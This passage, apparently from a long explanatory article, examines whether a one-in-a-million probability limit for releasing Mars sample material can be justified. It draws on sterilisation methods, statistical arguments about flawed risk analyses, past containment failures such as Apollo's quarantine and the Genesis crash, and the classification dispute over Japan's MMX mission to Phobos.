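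More testing also can't make up for tests that are blind to Martian life. Suppose the starting probability is one in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that the instruments cannot recognise Martian biology of any kind. Even after an unlimited number of clean results, the probability of undetected life would still be about

0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵

or one in 100,000, ten times the threshold. The blind spot acts like a shared cause of failure in a spacecraft.

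Cressie's one-in-a-million threshold caps the chance that a sample contains living organisms when scientists decide to let it out of containment, whereas the release limit covers the accidental escape of any unsterilised particle, alive or not. If 30 tubes each just met Cressie's threshold, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one contained something alive would be about 30 in a million. Wrongly clearing a sample could also send grams of rock to laboratories around the world, while a leaking seal might release a speck.

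Cressie's abstract gives one in a million only as an example, and McDonnell and colleagues leave the acceptable risk for others to set. One of the European Science Foundation's recommendations (2026) applies until the samples "can be proven to be harmless". No number of clean subsamples can prove that, so somebody will have to decide what probability of harm is acceptable.

### After a positive or unclear result

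If scientists found recent organic material that might be Martian, they would begin what the team calls "hold and review", keeping the samples in containment while they planned further tests. If important questions remained, a panel of experts would decide what to do next. Scientists could continue studying the discovery inside the facility in the meantime.

It's much less clear how a hold would end. Scientists would next need to know whether the material is alive and can reproduce, and the team could not identify a definitive way to find out. They could try to grow it, and if something grew, they would know that it was dangerous to let out. But nobody knows what conditions a Martian microbe would need, so they would learn very little if nothing grew.

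A clear discovery of recent Martian life would therefore probably keep the samples in containment indefinitely, unless scientists sterilised them.

### Sterilising the samples instead

Sterilising a sample removes the need to determine what is in the rock, but the method has to work all the way through it. In its survey of standard methods, ESF rules out ultraviolet light, reactive gases and gas plasma because they work only on surfaces. Heat and ionising radiation, such as gamma rays, can treat material in bulk. Steam works at lower temperatures than dry heat, but moisture can damage sensitive materials.

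Craven and colleagues report the conclusions of the Sterilization Working Group, which brought together 20 to 30 experts for three workshops in 2019 and 2020. The group favoured heat, chemicals, ultraviolet light and low-temperature plasma. The last three treat only surfaces, which suits the group's main concern, stray dust on a spacecraft. Of the four, only heat could sterilise the inside of a rock.

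The group agreed that agencies could choose methods based on "biology as we know it", because it expected even life with a separate origin to be held together by the same kinds of chemical bonds. This is a good argument for strong heat, which breaks up large organic molecules whatever organism made them. It's a weaker argument for ultraviolet light and other treatments that work by damaging DNA, because Martian life might not have any. The group reached its view through qualitative discussion and left tests of the methods on hardy Earth microbes and on proteins for later.

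Such tests can mislead even when the microbes come from Earth. ESF gives three reasons why nothing might grow in the laboratory afterwards: the microbes are dead, they lack the conditions they need, or they have temporarily stopped growing in response to stress. Ultraviolet light can cause this dormancy, so a treatment could make living microbes look dead. Dyes and chemical tests can reveal signs of life in cells that won't grow, but many of these tests detect the membranes, genes and enzymes of Earth life.

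Sterilisation would also damage some of the scientific evidence in the samples. McDonnell and colleagues include heat and radiation among the things that break down organic molecules and erase evidence of their origin. A geologist could still study a sterilised sample's minerals, but the sample would be much less useful to a biologist looking for traces of life, who would have to work on untreated rock inside the facility. The team lists procedures for releasing samples, including by sterilisation, among the work still to be done.

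## Can a claim of one in a million be believed?

For the Mars mission, engineers planned to use models, component records and simulated flights as evidence, because they couldn't test the failure rate directly. A returning capsule flies once, and checking a rate of one in a million would take millions of flights.

### Three million missions without a failure

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes a simple rule that surgeons use to judge an operation that has not yet gone wrong. If *n* operations have passed without a disaster, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of disasters is no higher than about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 1%.

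The 3 comes from a short calculation. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* trials in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p*, *p* is very close to 3/*n*. A *p* of 10⁻⁶ therefore requires about three million trials without a failure. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million.

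Engineers can reduce the number of tests needed by testing parts instead of whole missions. If a release requires three independent barriers to fail, each barrier needs a failure rate of only one in 100, and about 300 tests of each without a failure would support that. Nine hundred tests are feasible. But they support a claim of one in a million only if the barriers are independent and a test on Earth closely reproduces a landing at more than 2,000 times the force of gravity after years in space, and the tests cannot establish either condition.

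The rule of three also ignores everything engineers know apart from the count. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using that knowledge as the starting point of a Bayesian calculation, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". This is sensible for a capsule, since its designers know a good deal about carbon fibre and the atmosphere. But when the target is so small, the result can depend almost entirely on the starting point. Suppose the engineers' knowledge is worth a million imaginary flights, with an expected failure rate of one in a million. Twenty-five real flights without a failure would then move the estimate only from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,025.

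### The chance that the analysis is wrong

A claim of 10⁻⁶ therefore rests on a model, and the model might be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out what follows from that. A risk analysis, they point out, gives the probability of an accident only on the assumption that the analysis is sound. If X is the accident and A means that the analysis is sound, the probability people actually care about is

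P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose a PRA for a Mars mission gives a release probability of exactly one in a million. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance that the PRA has a serious flaw, and a one in 100 chance of a release if it does. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁶ × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

which is eleven times the limit. Almost all of this comes from the possibility of a flaw.

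Nobody knows the right values for the two new inputs. The table gives the overall chance of a release, as a multiple of the limit, for a range of values.

| Chance that the analysis is flawed | Release 1 in 10 if flawed | Release 1 in 100 if flawed | Release 1 in 1,000 if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,001 | 101 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 101 | 11 | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 2 | 1.1 |

The European standard calls for a PRA, so in practice reviewers check P(X|A) against the limit. Lowering that figure hardly reduces the overall chance. If the PRA in the example had given 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁶, the overall chance would still be ten times the limit. The wide margin that NASA planned for parts of its case protects well against errors in a quantity, such as a dust count that is too low by a factor of 50, but not against a route to release that the engineers left out.

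Making a release unlikely even when the analysis is flawed would help more. An extra container of a different design does this without anyone having to know the flaw in advance, and so does a trajectory that misses Earth unless controllers change it.

### How often are careful analyses flawed?

Ord and colleagues used retractions of scientific papers to look for a rough rate of flawed work. A study of a large biomedical database found that journals had retracted about six papers in 100,000. Using a statistical model, the study estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flawed papers is presumably higher. But a spacecraft's safety analysis is checked far more thoroughly than most papers are. The one in 1,000 in the example above is a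 guess, but the retraction data give it some support.

They also divide the ways an analysis can fail into theory, model and calculation. For the path of ESA's orbiter, the theory is gravity, which nobody seriously doubts at this level of precision. The model includes less certain things, such as how often a thruster fails. The calculation can go wrong through ordinary mistakes. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because a contractor's software used imperial units and NASA's expected metric ones. The theory behind sterilising dust with ultraviolet light is weaker, because it assumes that Martian life would have much the same chemistry as ours.

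Good physicists can make such errors even when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of four to eight megatons. They had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb produced 15 megatons. The fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman.

The closest parallel to the Mars limit is a safety report on a particle collider at Brookhaven. Some people feared that the collider might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists put the risk below two in a billion per year, partly because natural cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of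 at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

The argument did have a flaw. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to observe the planet if it had been destroyed. They corrected the argument and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. So one can fairly object that the world is usually just as safe when a safety argument turns out to be flawed.

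The objection works better for physics than for engineering. Whether strange matter can exist doesn't depend on what physicists write about it, but a spacecraft's design does depend on what its designers believe, so a mistake about how a part works may cause a flaw in the part.

Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that extra uncertainty could just as easily lower the risk as raise it. An estimate of one in a million can fall by at most one in a million, but it can rise by far more. Another objection is that their argument would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. They reply that nobody has a plausible mechanism by which a pencil could end the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. A Mars sample is different because there is at least a conceivable mechanism, and leaving the rock on Mars avoids it.

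They also accept that their own argument might be wrong. But even someone who thought it was 90% likely to be wrong, and gave the other 10% to the result of eleven in a million, would get about two in a million for the Mars example, which is still over the limit.

Their preferred remedy is to support a conclusion with several independent arguments. A 2008 study of whether the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva could create a dangerous black hole did this, arguing that such black holes should evaporate, that they would probably be harmless even if they didn't, and that old stars would not have survived if they were dangerous. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists behind the study had also spoken of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning must be dozens of orders of magnitude larger, so the figure adds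 nothing to the arguments.

Mars sample return also has two arguments for its safety. Engineers argue that nothing will get out, and biologists argue that anything that did would probably be harmless. The arguments are fairly independent, because a flaw in the seals would not make a Martian microbe any more infectious. The biologists' argument is therefore a reason to think the chance of harm is well below the chance of a release, but it doesn't show that a mission meets the release limit.

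### The Apollo quarantine

NASA's quarantine of the first Moon crews is the only large-scale attempt to contain material from another world, and it went badly. Beforehand, in February 1966, NASA's deputy administrator had told a congressional subcommittee that the agency "must not take any risks" (Carter, 2001, *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs*). The following month George Mueller, the head of manned space flight, put the chance of bringing back anything deadly at one in 100 million. At hearings later that year he put it at one in a billion and called this the biologists' best estimate. Carter could find no explanation for the tenfold change.

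A chronology in the National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) describes how the landing plan came to have a serious flaw. NASA had intended to lift the capsule onto an aircraft carrier with the crew still inside. In October 1966 it discovered that no carrier had a crane rated to do this in high seas, so the astronauts would have to climb out in the water. The government committee overseeing the quarantine accepted this change because it expected the capsule's air system to filter out any germs during the flight home. Its reasoning overlooked the loose Moon dust that the astronauts would track inside.

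When the committee discussed the dust again in April 1968, NASA was committed to the mission plan and asked the astronauts to vacuum the cabin on the way home. The committee noticed that the capsule would vent its air into the atmosphere at 10,000 feet, but NASA considered a 30-pound filter too heavy. Yet Deccan Herald's *Cosmic Luck* describes a 1965 memo in which a NASA official wrote that the agency had a moral duty to prevent contamination even if that changed the mission's weight, cost or schedule.

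After Apollo 11 came down in the Pacific on 24 July 1969, a Navy swimmer opened the hatch to throw in three isolation suits, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Apollo 11*. Crew member Michael Collins later made fun of this in an interview quoted in *Apollo 11 Moon Landing Had a Plan for Lunar Germs*, saying that if the cabin had been full of lunar germs, they would all have come out when the hatch opened.

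Carter describes a late 1968 inspection of the receiving laboratory in Houston that found 140 deficiencies, and a month-long rehearsal in March 1969 in which every laboratory in the building broke containment at least once. The technical staff thought another rehearsal in June went no better, but a senior manager standing in for the laboratory's director called it a success and certified the building.

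Containment of the Apollo lunar samples failed more than once. Dagomar Degroot, a historian at Georgetown University, found in the archives that 24 workers were quarantined after exposure to Apollo 11 material, Deccan Herald reports. A 1969 newspaper account, *NASA Quarantines Frondel After Accident*, gives only five. During the next mission's quarantine, a cut glove exposed 11 more people. The National Research Council's chronology adds that others in the area ran off before the guards arrived.

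Degroot's most serious finding is that NASA kept telling the public it could protect the planet even though officials knew that scientists thought a quarantine would probably fail. At a 1964 conference, scientists had agreed that a quarantine was necessary but would at best slow the germs down while people looked for a countermeasure. In Degroot's view, the quarantine looked like a success "only because it was not needed".

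The National Research Council had reached much the same conclusion two decades earlier. It wrote that if the Moon had carried lethal microbes, they would have infected Earth in two places, the Pacific and Houston. It also explained how one failure led to others. Many of the laboratory's staff were sure that the Moon was sterile and knew about the open hatch, so they saw little point in strict rules in Houston, and many breaches went unreported. Staff handling Martian rock might feel the same, since most experts expect it to be harmless.

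A Mars mission would avoid some of Apollo's problems. It would have no astronauts to rescue, far less rock to handle and no presidential deadline. Also, no one tried to hold Apollo to a numerical release limit. Such a limit would have exposed the problem immediately, because opening a dusty capsule in the ocean makes a release close to certain. But officials already knew about the hatch and the vent, and were unwilling to delay the Moon landing because of them.

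### Genesis, and the capsules that landed safely

Genesis was a NASA spacecraft that collected particles from the solar wind. On 8 September 2004 its capsule entered the atmosphere over Utah on exactly the planned course, but no parachute opened. It hit the desert at 193 miles per hour (311 km/h) and broke open.

NASA's *Genesis Mishap Investigation Board Report* traces the crash to switches, narrower than a pencil, that were supposed to sense the capsule slowing down. Inside each switch, a plunger was supposed to press against a spring as the force rose above three times gravity, then move back as the force fell, starting the parachute timer. The designers had drawn the switches upside down on the circuit board, so the plungers could never move the right way.

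Genesis had two electronics units with two switches each, and either unit could have opened the parachutes. Suppose someone had estimated that each switch had a one in 1,000 chance of failing. A unit needed both of its switches, so it would fail about once in 500 flights. If the failures were independent, both units would fail together about four times in a million flights. But all four switches were backwards, as *Investigators Find Preliminary Cause of Genesis Crash* (2004) reports, so the true probability of failure was 1. No calculation based on the reliability of the parts could have caught this common-cause failure.

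The error got past every check. Engineers had planned to spin the unit in a centrifuge, which would have revealed the error, but they replaced the test with a comparison of drawings by an electrical engineer who had little experience of mechanical ones. Managers heard about the change in a single cryptic bullet point at two reviews, and nobody later remembered discussing it. A separate "red team" of reviewers had three days for its assessment and assumed that a circuit borrowed from an earlier spacecraft, Stardust, needed less attention.

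This matters because the remedies Ord and colleagues propose include red teams, and Genesis had one. A second review reduces the chance of a flaw only if the reviewers do not share the first team's assumptions, and here nearly everyone trusted the borrowed design.

Six capsules have since brought back material from beyond Earth, and all landed intact: Stardust in 2006, Japan's Hayabusa in 2010 and Hayabusa2 in 2020, China's Chang'e 5 in 2020 and Chang'e 6 in 2024, and NASA's OSIRIS-REx in 2023. Seven landings are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, since one failure among them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 58%.

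OSIRIS-REx landed safely, but its small first parachute did not open as planned. The large parachute opened anyway. NASA concluded that the design documents had probably used the word "main" for two different things, which led engineers to wire the signals in the wrong order. A mistake in the design documents had also caused the Genesis failure 19 years earlier.

The Mars capsule would have had no parachute, so neither fault could have affected it. Its designers also worked to a much stricter standard than the Genesis team, which had a tight budget and no duty to contain its harmless cargo. Genesis's failure rate therefore doesn't apply to a Mars mission. The crash is better evidence about the chance of a flaw in the analysis, and it makes an estimate of one in 1,000 for that chance look rather optimistic.

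### Accidents in high-containment laboratories

Laboratories that handle dangerous germs have a much longer record. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby used American accident reports to estimate how often staff in biosafety level 3 laboratories, the second-highest level, caught the germs they studied. They counted four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. At that rate, a laboratory operating for ten years would have about a 2% chance of at least one infection.

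Some laboratory accidents spread infection outside the laboratory. After the 2003 SARS epidemic ended, the virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. The Taipei case happened in a laboratory at the highest containment level. In Beijing the infection spread beyond the staff and killed one worker's mother. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research site at Pirbright in England, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle on nearby farms.

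A Mars laboratory would have a lower infection rate, because the rock is probably lifeless and would sit inside sealed cabinets. But the European rule would also count a speck of dust that left the building on a worker's sleeve, even if nobody fell ill. Breaches of that kind must be more common than infections, and most would go unnoticed. To stay within one in a million over ten years, a Mars laboratory would have to leak about 20,000 times less often than those American laboratories infected their staff. Better cabinets might achieve much of that reduction, but nobody has shown that they could achieve all of it.

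### The Space Shuttle's official odds

NASA has claimed very small probabilities before. After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman joined the investigation and asked people at NASA how likely they had thought a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. Working engineers gave figures of around one in 100, while managers went as low as one in 100,000.

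NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters (*Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*), or about one loss every 68 flights. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

The flight record could not have supported the managers' figure. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle's 25th flight, and the 24 successes before it were compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%. The engineers had the same flight record, but they knew which parts had given trouble, and their estimate turned out to be close. So expert judgement can produce a useful probability without a long record, at least when the answer is around one in 100. The managers' mistake was to claim the level of safety they needed without evidence for anything close to it.

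*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the *Challenger* launch to defend rough probabilities. It points out that the engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials either, and argues that people must work with imprecise expert estimates whenever a choice is unavoidable. That is a good reason to listen to a warning based on weak evidence, but a much poorer reason to accept a reassurance based on it, particularly when the choice is avoidable, as it is with rocks that could stay on Mars.

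### Which uses of the number survive

Defenders of the limit can concede most of this and still argue that one in a million was meant to make engineers design a better spacecraft, and was never a forecast. ESA comes close to this position when it describes its PRA as a check on redundancy and not an actual quantification.

The number is most useful for finding weak points. ESA used its calculations to identify the few days when the orbiter would be on course for Earth as one such point, and the engineers concentrated redundancy on that period. That choice did not depend on the total risk estimate being right. A less demanding limit, such as one in 1,000, might have let them stop looking for weak points sooner.

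Exceeding the limit is also a good reason to reject a design. If a mission's own analysis puts the chance of release at one in 10,000, reviewers should not approve the design in the hope that the analysis overstates the risk, unless they can identify the cautious assumption responsible. Because unknown flaws usually add risk, a failing result is fairly trustworthy, but a passing result shows only that the mission has no *known* problem large enough to break the limit.

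A probability target alone doesn't ensure useful redundancy. A team can lower the calculated probability by adding a second copy of the same part, which is the kind of backup Genesis had. This lowers it almost as much as adding a different kind of part would, so reviewers would have to ask for variety separately.

Stopping points are still partly useful. A rule that controllers must keep the spacecraft away from Earth if its systems fall below a set standard is worth having, and it is easier to obey if everyone has agreed on it before launch. But it works only for faults that controllers can detect. The Genesis team had set aside four hours before releasing the capsule to deal with any problem, but saw none, because the upside-down switches showed no sign of a fault until the capsule started to slow down. Even when faults are visible, managers may go ahead, as Apollo's did.

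The probability itself deserves some trust in one area, the simulation of orbits. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that people can predict very rare events correctly, as lottery operators do. A lottery has a simple mechanism and a great many draws, and ESA's simulations of a dead spacecraft's path around the Sun come close to that. A claim that a particular orbit has less than a one in a million chance of meeting Earth within a century is believable, provided the spacecraft really is in that orbit.

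No such case exists for the mission as a whole, from the seal on the container to decades of handling in a laboratory. An agency could honestly tell the public that it had looked hard for ways the material might escape, dealt with all those it found, and estimated the remaining risk at below one in a million, but not that the true chance of a release is that low. The distinction matters most to anyone who multiplies the probability by the number of people at risk. In the worst case, where any release kills everyone, allowing for a flawed analysis would raise the expected toll from 8,000 deaths to about 88,000, using the illustrative figures given earlier.

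## What happened when the limit was applied to the moons of Mars?

Space agencies have used the one-in-a-million figure to settle a mission's category only once, for Japan's Martian Moons eXploration (MMX) mission. MMX is to bring back soil from Phobos, the larger of Mars's two moons. Nobody expects Phobos to have life of its own, but asteroid impacts on Mars throw rock into space, and some of it lands on Phobos and the smaller moon, Deimos. If Mars has life, a sample from either moon could contain some of it. The planetary scientist Jay Melosh told Gardner (2012) that a Phobos sample "would almost surely contain Martian material". Chappaz, Melosh and colleagues (2012) had studied the problem in *Transfer of Impact Ejecta Material from the Surface of Mars* for Phobos-Grunt, a Russian spacecraft meant to return 200 grams from Phobos.

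Two teams tried to work out the chance. ESA paid for a European study called SterLim, short for "sterilisation limits", and the Japanese space agency, JAXA, set up its own group. In 2016 NASA and ESA asked for an outside review. *Planetary Protection Classification of Sample Return Missions from the Martian Moons* (2019), by a joint committee of the US National Academies and ESF, compared the two teams' models.

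### The same number with a different job

For rock from Mars itself, the limit applies to the chance that something escapes from a container. ESA gave the SterLim team a different requirement for Phobos. SterLim (2017) presented it as a limit of one in a million on the probability that an unsterilised Martian particle of 0.01 μm or more "is in a sample returned from Phobos". If the mission met this limit, it would be an unrestricted Earth return and nobody would have to contain the sample; otherwise it would be restricted. This requirement is closer to the threshold for letting Mars samples out of the laboratory under Cressie's statistics than to the release limit.

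The limit also creates an abrupt cutoff. A mission with a chance of 1.1 in a million would need a high-containment laboratory, while one with a chance of 0.9 in a million would not.

The Japanese papers attribute this requirement to COSPAR's policy, but the current policy contains no such number. The SterLim slides list the requirement among those in ESA's statement of work.

### From Martian ground to a sample

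The Japanese calculation has two parts. *Assessment of the probability of microbial contamination for sample return* (Fujita, Kurosawa and colleagues, 2019) covers the microbes' departure from Mars, and Kurosawa, Genda and colleagues (2019) cover their transfer to the moons.

The calculation starts with the number of microbes in a kilogram of Martian ground. Nobody knows this number, so Fujita and colleagues looked at the driest and coldest places on Earth. In the Atacama Desert and the Antarctic permafrost, microbe counts tend to fall as the ground gets drier and colder. One Antarctic valley with an average temperature of −23 °C has only a few million cells per kilogram, and Mars averages about −60 °C. The team took 100 million cells per kilogram as its worst case and about 30 million as the most likely value. Neither team reduced its figures to allow for the chance that Mars has no life,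 so both models are cautious.

A rock must leave Mars at 3.8 km/s or more to reach Phobos, and only an impact can throw it that fast. The Japanese team concentrated on the impact that made the 10 km wide crater Zunil between 100,000 and a million years ago. Some older impacts threw up far more rock, but radiation would have sterilised it by now. In the team's simulation, rock moving this fast heated up to more than 1,000 kelvin (about 730 °C), which would kill nearly everything in it. But some Martian meteorites show no sign of such heating, so the team assumed that one microbe in ten survives. It found that passing through the thin Martian air does little harm to microbes inside rocks at least 10 cm across.

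Zunil's debris flew roughly west and the moons orbit east, so the rocks hit Phobos almost head-on, and few microbes would have survived. Each rock broke up and made a crater about 10 metres wide. About a fifth of the rock stayed on the crater floor, mixed into a metre or so of soil. The rest escaped into orbit around Mars and later settled over the whole moon in a layer about a tenth of a millimetre thick. Radiation would sterilise nearly all of that layer within about 2,000 years.

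Soil shields whatever is buried in it from radiation, so a deeper sample is riskier. Kurosawa and colleagues used SterLim's data for a virus called MS2, which withstood radiation better than anything else SterLim tested. After 100,000 years, about one in 7,000 of the viruses would survive on average in the top centimetre, but one in seven would survive in the top 10 cm.

The table combines these steps for 100 grams of soil from the top 5 cm of Phobos, using the team's main values, which are rounded here.

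| Step | Value | Living microbes left |
|---|---|---|
| Microbes in Martian ground | 100 million per kg | 100 million per kg |
| Survive being thrown off Mars | 1 in 10 | 10 million per kg |
| Survive hitting Phobos | 2.9 in 100,000 | 290 per kg of Martian rock |
| Mix with Phobos soil | About 1 part in 100,000 | 0.003 per kg of soil |
| Survive 100,000 years of radiation | About 1 in 10 | 0.0003 per kg |
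| Sampler happens to hit one of the craters | 3.4% | 0.00001 per kg |
| Sample size | 0.1 kg | 0.000001 |

The last figure is the average number of living microbes in a sample. When the average is this small, it is practically the same as the chance of picking up one. A 100-gram sample could therefore reach a depth of about 5 cm on Phobos, or about 3 cm on Deimos, and stay within the limit.

Kurosawa and colleagues then ran 100,000 simulations for a 30-gram sample from Phobos, varying four of the inputs. The chance of picking up a living microbe ranged from one in 100 billion to one in 100,000, and the most likely value was one in 100 million. They concluded with 99% confidence that a 30-gram sample from the top 10 cm would meet the limit, though that confidence covers only the uncertainty they put into the model.

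### The inputs that moved the answer

According to Fujita and colleagues, the original SterLim study found that a mission could break the limit "with a high probability". The two models followed much the same chain of events but used different values.

| Input | SterLim | Japanese team | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbes per kg of Martian ground | 10⁵ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁸ at worst | SterLim's top value is 2 orders of magnitude higher |
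| Survive being thrown off Mars | All | 1 in 10 | 1 order |
| Survive hitting Phobos | 1 in 10 | 2.9 in 100,000 | 3.5 orders |
| Share of rock that stays where it lands | 78% | 22% | About half an order |
| Arrival of Martian rock | Steady over 10 million years | One impact, at least 100,000 years ago | Not a single factor |

The gap is larger than the first row shows, because SterLim counted colonies grown in a laboratory, while the Japanese team counted cells, many of which never form colonies.

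The two teams also disagreed about how much Martian rock had reached Phobos. SterLim estimated 1.6 million kg, while the Japanese team gave the reviewers a figure of 50 million kg, about 30 times as much. The higher figure made the Japanese model look *less* safe, and the National Academies committee could not explain the difference. The published Japanese paper gives an average of 2 million kg for the Zunil impact.

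The biggest numerical gap concerns how many microbes survive the crash into Phobos. SterLim had fired small basalt cylinders containing microbes from a gas gun into imitation Phobos soil. ESA had asked for speeds of up to 4.5 km/s, but according to the committee, the tests stopped at 1.8 km/s and results at the same speed differed by many orders of magnitude. SterLim assumed that one microbe in ten survives at any speed, because its model put the average impact speed below 2 km/s.

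The Japanese team expected faster impacts, so it fitted a curve to SterLim's data and extended it:

share surviving = exp(−9.5 × 10⁻⁶ × V¹·⁸)

where V is the speed in metres per second. The curve gives about 9% survival at 1 km/s, one in 4,000 at 2 km/s and one in 30 million at 3 km/s, so most of the benefit comes from speeds at which nobody had tested. An exponent of 4.3 would have matched the data best, but the team thought that physically unrealistic. It chose 1.8, which lets more microbes survive at high speeds.

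The committee called extrapolating from these data "ill-advised", and the SterLim team told it that the Japanese generalisations were unfounded. The committee also thought the experiment might have underestimated survival, because hot gas from the gun might have killed some microbes before impact and others might have been lost with fragments that nobody recovered. If one in ten microbes survived the crash, as SterLim assumed, the result in the first table would rise from one in a million to about one in 300.

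Fujita and colleagues thought the most important difference was timing. If Martian rock arrives steadily, some of the rock on Phobos today must have landed too recently for radiation to have sterilised it. If nearly all of it came from one old impact, that rock has had at least 100,000 years of radiation. The Japanese picture of a single old impact is more realistic, because large impacts are rare and account for most of the transfer.

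The result is directly proportional to the number of microbes assumed to be on Mars. With SterLim's highest value, the result in the first table would be one in 10,000. Fujita and colleagues admitted that the choice of a baseline was "of political nature rather than of scientific". They found one independent check, a study of how many microbes could live on the chemical energy in the Martian atmosphere without changing its composition. Spread through the top 200 metres of the crust, that maximum comes to about 40 million cells per kilogram, close to their own estimate. But this check also assumes that the microbes live in a particular way.

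The fixed limit made the dispute precise by requiring both teams to give a value for each step. Reviewers could then see that the disagreement about "safety" was largely about impact speeds and dates. But measurements were still missing, and plausible choices for a single input could move the result from one side of the limit to the other.

Comparing the two moons shows how fragile the results were. In the Japanese model, Deimos receives about a fiftieth as much Martian rock as Phobos but ends up with more living microbes, because the rocks hit it more slowly. The committee pointed out that assuming a different survival rate for microbes on impact could remove this effect, and recommended treating the moons alike.

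### The crater that nobody had found

According to the National Academies, the SterLim team changed its advice to the committee during the review. It first recommended unrestricted return, then studied individual impacts and switched to restricted return before the committee's second meeting in 2018. The first recommendation is hard to reconcile with Fujita and colleagues' account of the team's results.

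The reason was that a large, young crater on Mars might have escaped notice. If one had, it could have sprayed Phobos with fresher material than Zunil did. SterLim argued that Phobos could not be called free of possible Martian life unless scientists could show, with more than 99.9999% probability, that every crater large enough to have done this was ancient.

No survey of craters is likely to give that much confidence. The demand is also stricter than the limit requires, since even a fresh crater would not guarantee a living microbe in a small sample. Kurosawa and colleagues instead multiplied the chance of a recent crater by the chance that a sample would then contain a living microbe. A crater of Zunil's size forms about once in a million years, so the chance that one formed in the past century is about one in 10,000. Its debris would be spread so thinly that the overall chance of picking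 up a living microbe would be about two in 100 million. Somewhat older craters were more of a problem, but sampling down to about 10 cm could still meet the limit if the sample weighed less than 60 grams.

The committee judged it "highly unlikely" that such a crater existed and had escaped detection. That is a reasonable reading of the surveys, but it gives no numerical probability to compare with one in a million.

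### What the reviewers relied on

Before publishing its papers, the Japanese team told the committee that it could not say whether the chance was above or below one in a million, mainly because nobody knew how many microbes Mars might have. The team instead offered a comparison with Martian meteorites, which the committee reworked.

A 100-gram sample from Phobos might contain about a hundredth of a gram of Martian rock. The committee estimated that about 100 million kg of rock from the Zunil impact has fallen to Earth over the past million years, or 10 trillion times as much. Some of it arrived soon after the impact, before radiation could do much damage to any microbes inside. After also accounting for microbial survival, the committee estimated that the sample would contain about 10⁻¹⁸ times as many living microbes as had already arrived naturally.

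The committee also estimated that meteorites had brought a trillion times as many living microbes as the sample would, even in the roughly 50,000 years that modern humans have existed. This seems too high, because the committee used the amount of rock that arrived over the full million years. Correcting that gives about 50 billion times as many, which makes no practical difference.

The strength of this argument is that it doesn't depend on the unknown number of microbes on Mars, because doubling that number would double both what reaches Earth naturally and what the spacecraft would bring. The comparison is also fairer for Phobos than for Mars, since rock on Phobos has already survived being blasted off the planet, as a meteorite has. The argument shows that the mission would add almost nothing to what Earth already receives, but ESA had asked a different question, whether the sample has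 less than a one-in-a-million chance of containing something alive.

The committee recommended unrestricted return for both moons. It cited the meteorites, the sterilisation that both models had found along the way, and drying, which both teams had left out. Phobos's surface repeatedly warms above freezing in a vacuum, and drying out at those temperatures kills even very hardy microbes within months. Drying is weaker support than it sounds, because the committee's own figures show that it acts mainly in roughly the top centimetre and has little effect below 2 cm, and MMX was designed to sample deeper than that.

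The committee also asked planetary protection specialists to develop a formal method for tracking how uncertainties build up through a chain of models. It ruled out applying its conclusions to samples from Mars itself, which would not have gone through any of the sterilising steps that material undergoes on its way to Phobos.

### The category and the launch

COSPAR's planetary protection panel agreed in 2019 to put MMX in Category V, unrestricted Earth return, with the stricter Category III for the outbound trip because the spacecraft might crash into Mars. *Planetary Protection and the Moons of Mars* (NASA, 2020) says the conditions allowed a sample of up to 100 grams from as deep as 8 cm. The Japanese team's main calculation used a depth of only 5 cm, but its simulations gave an average chance of about 0.26 in a million even at 10 cm. JAXA planned to take at least 10 grams from a depth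 of about 2 cm.

According to the same article, the decision means that the chance of a living Martian microbe in the sampling area is less than one in a million. The published Japanese papers support that statement if one accepts their inputs, but the reviewers never endorsed any figure.

MMX took off on 19 October 2026 and should bring its sample back in about five years, Live Science reports. JAXA will not need extraordinary measures to protect Earth from the sample.

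## Who can approve, refuse or change the limit?

COSPAR's panel agreed on the category for Japan's MMX mission but could not make Japan accept it. COSPAR's policy is guidance. It gains force when a space agency adopts it, and that agency can also interpret, waive or replace it.

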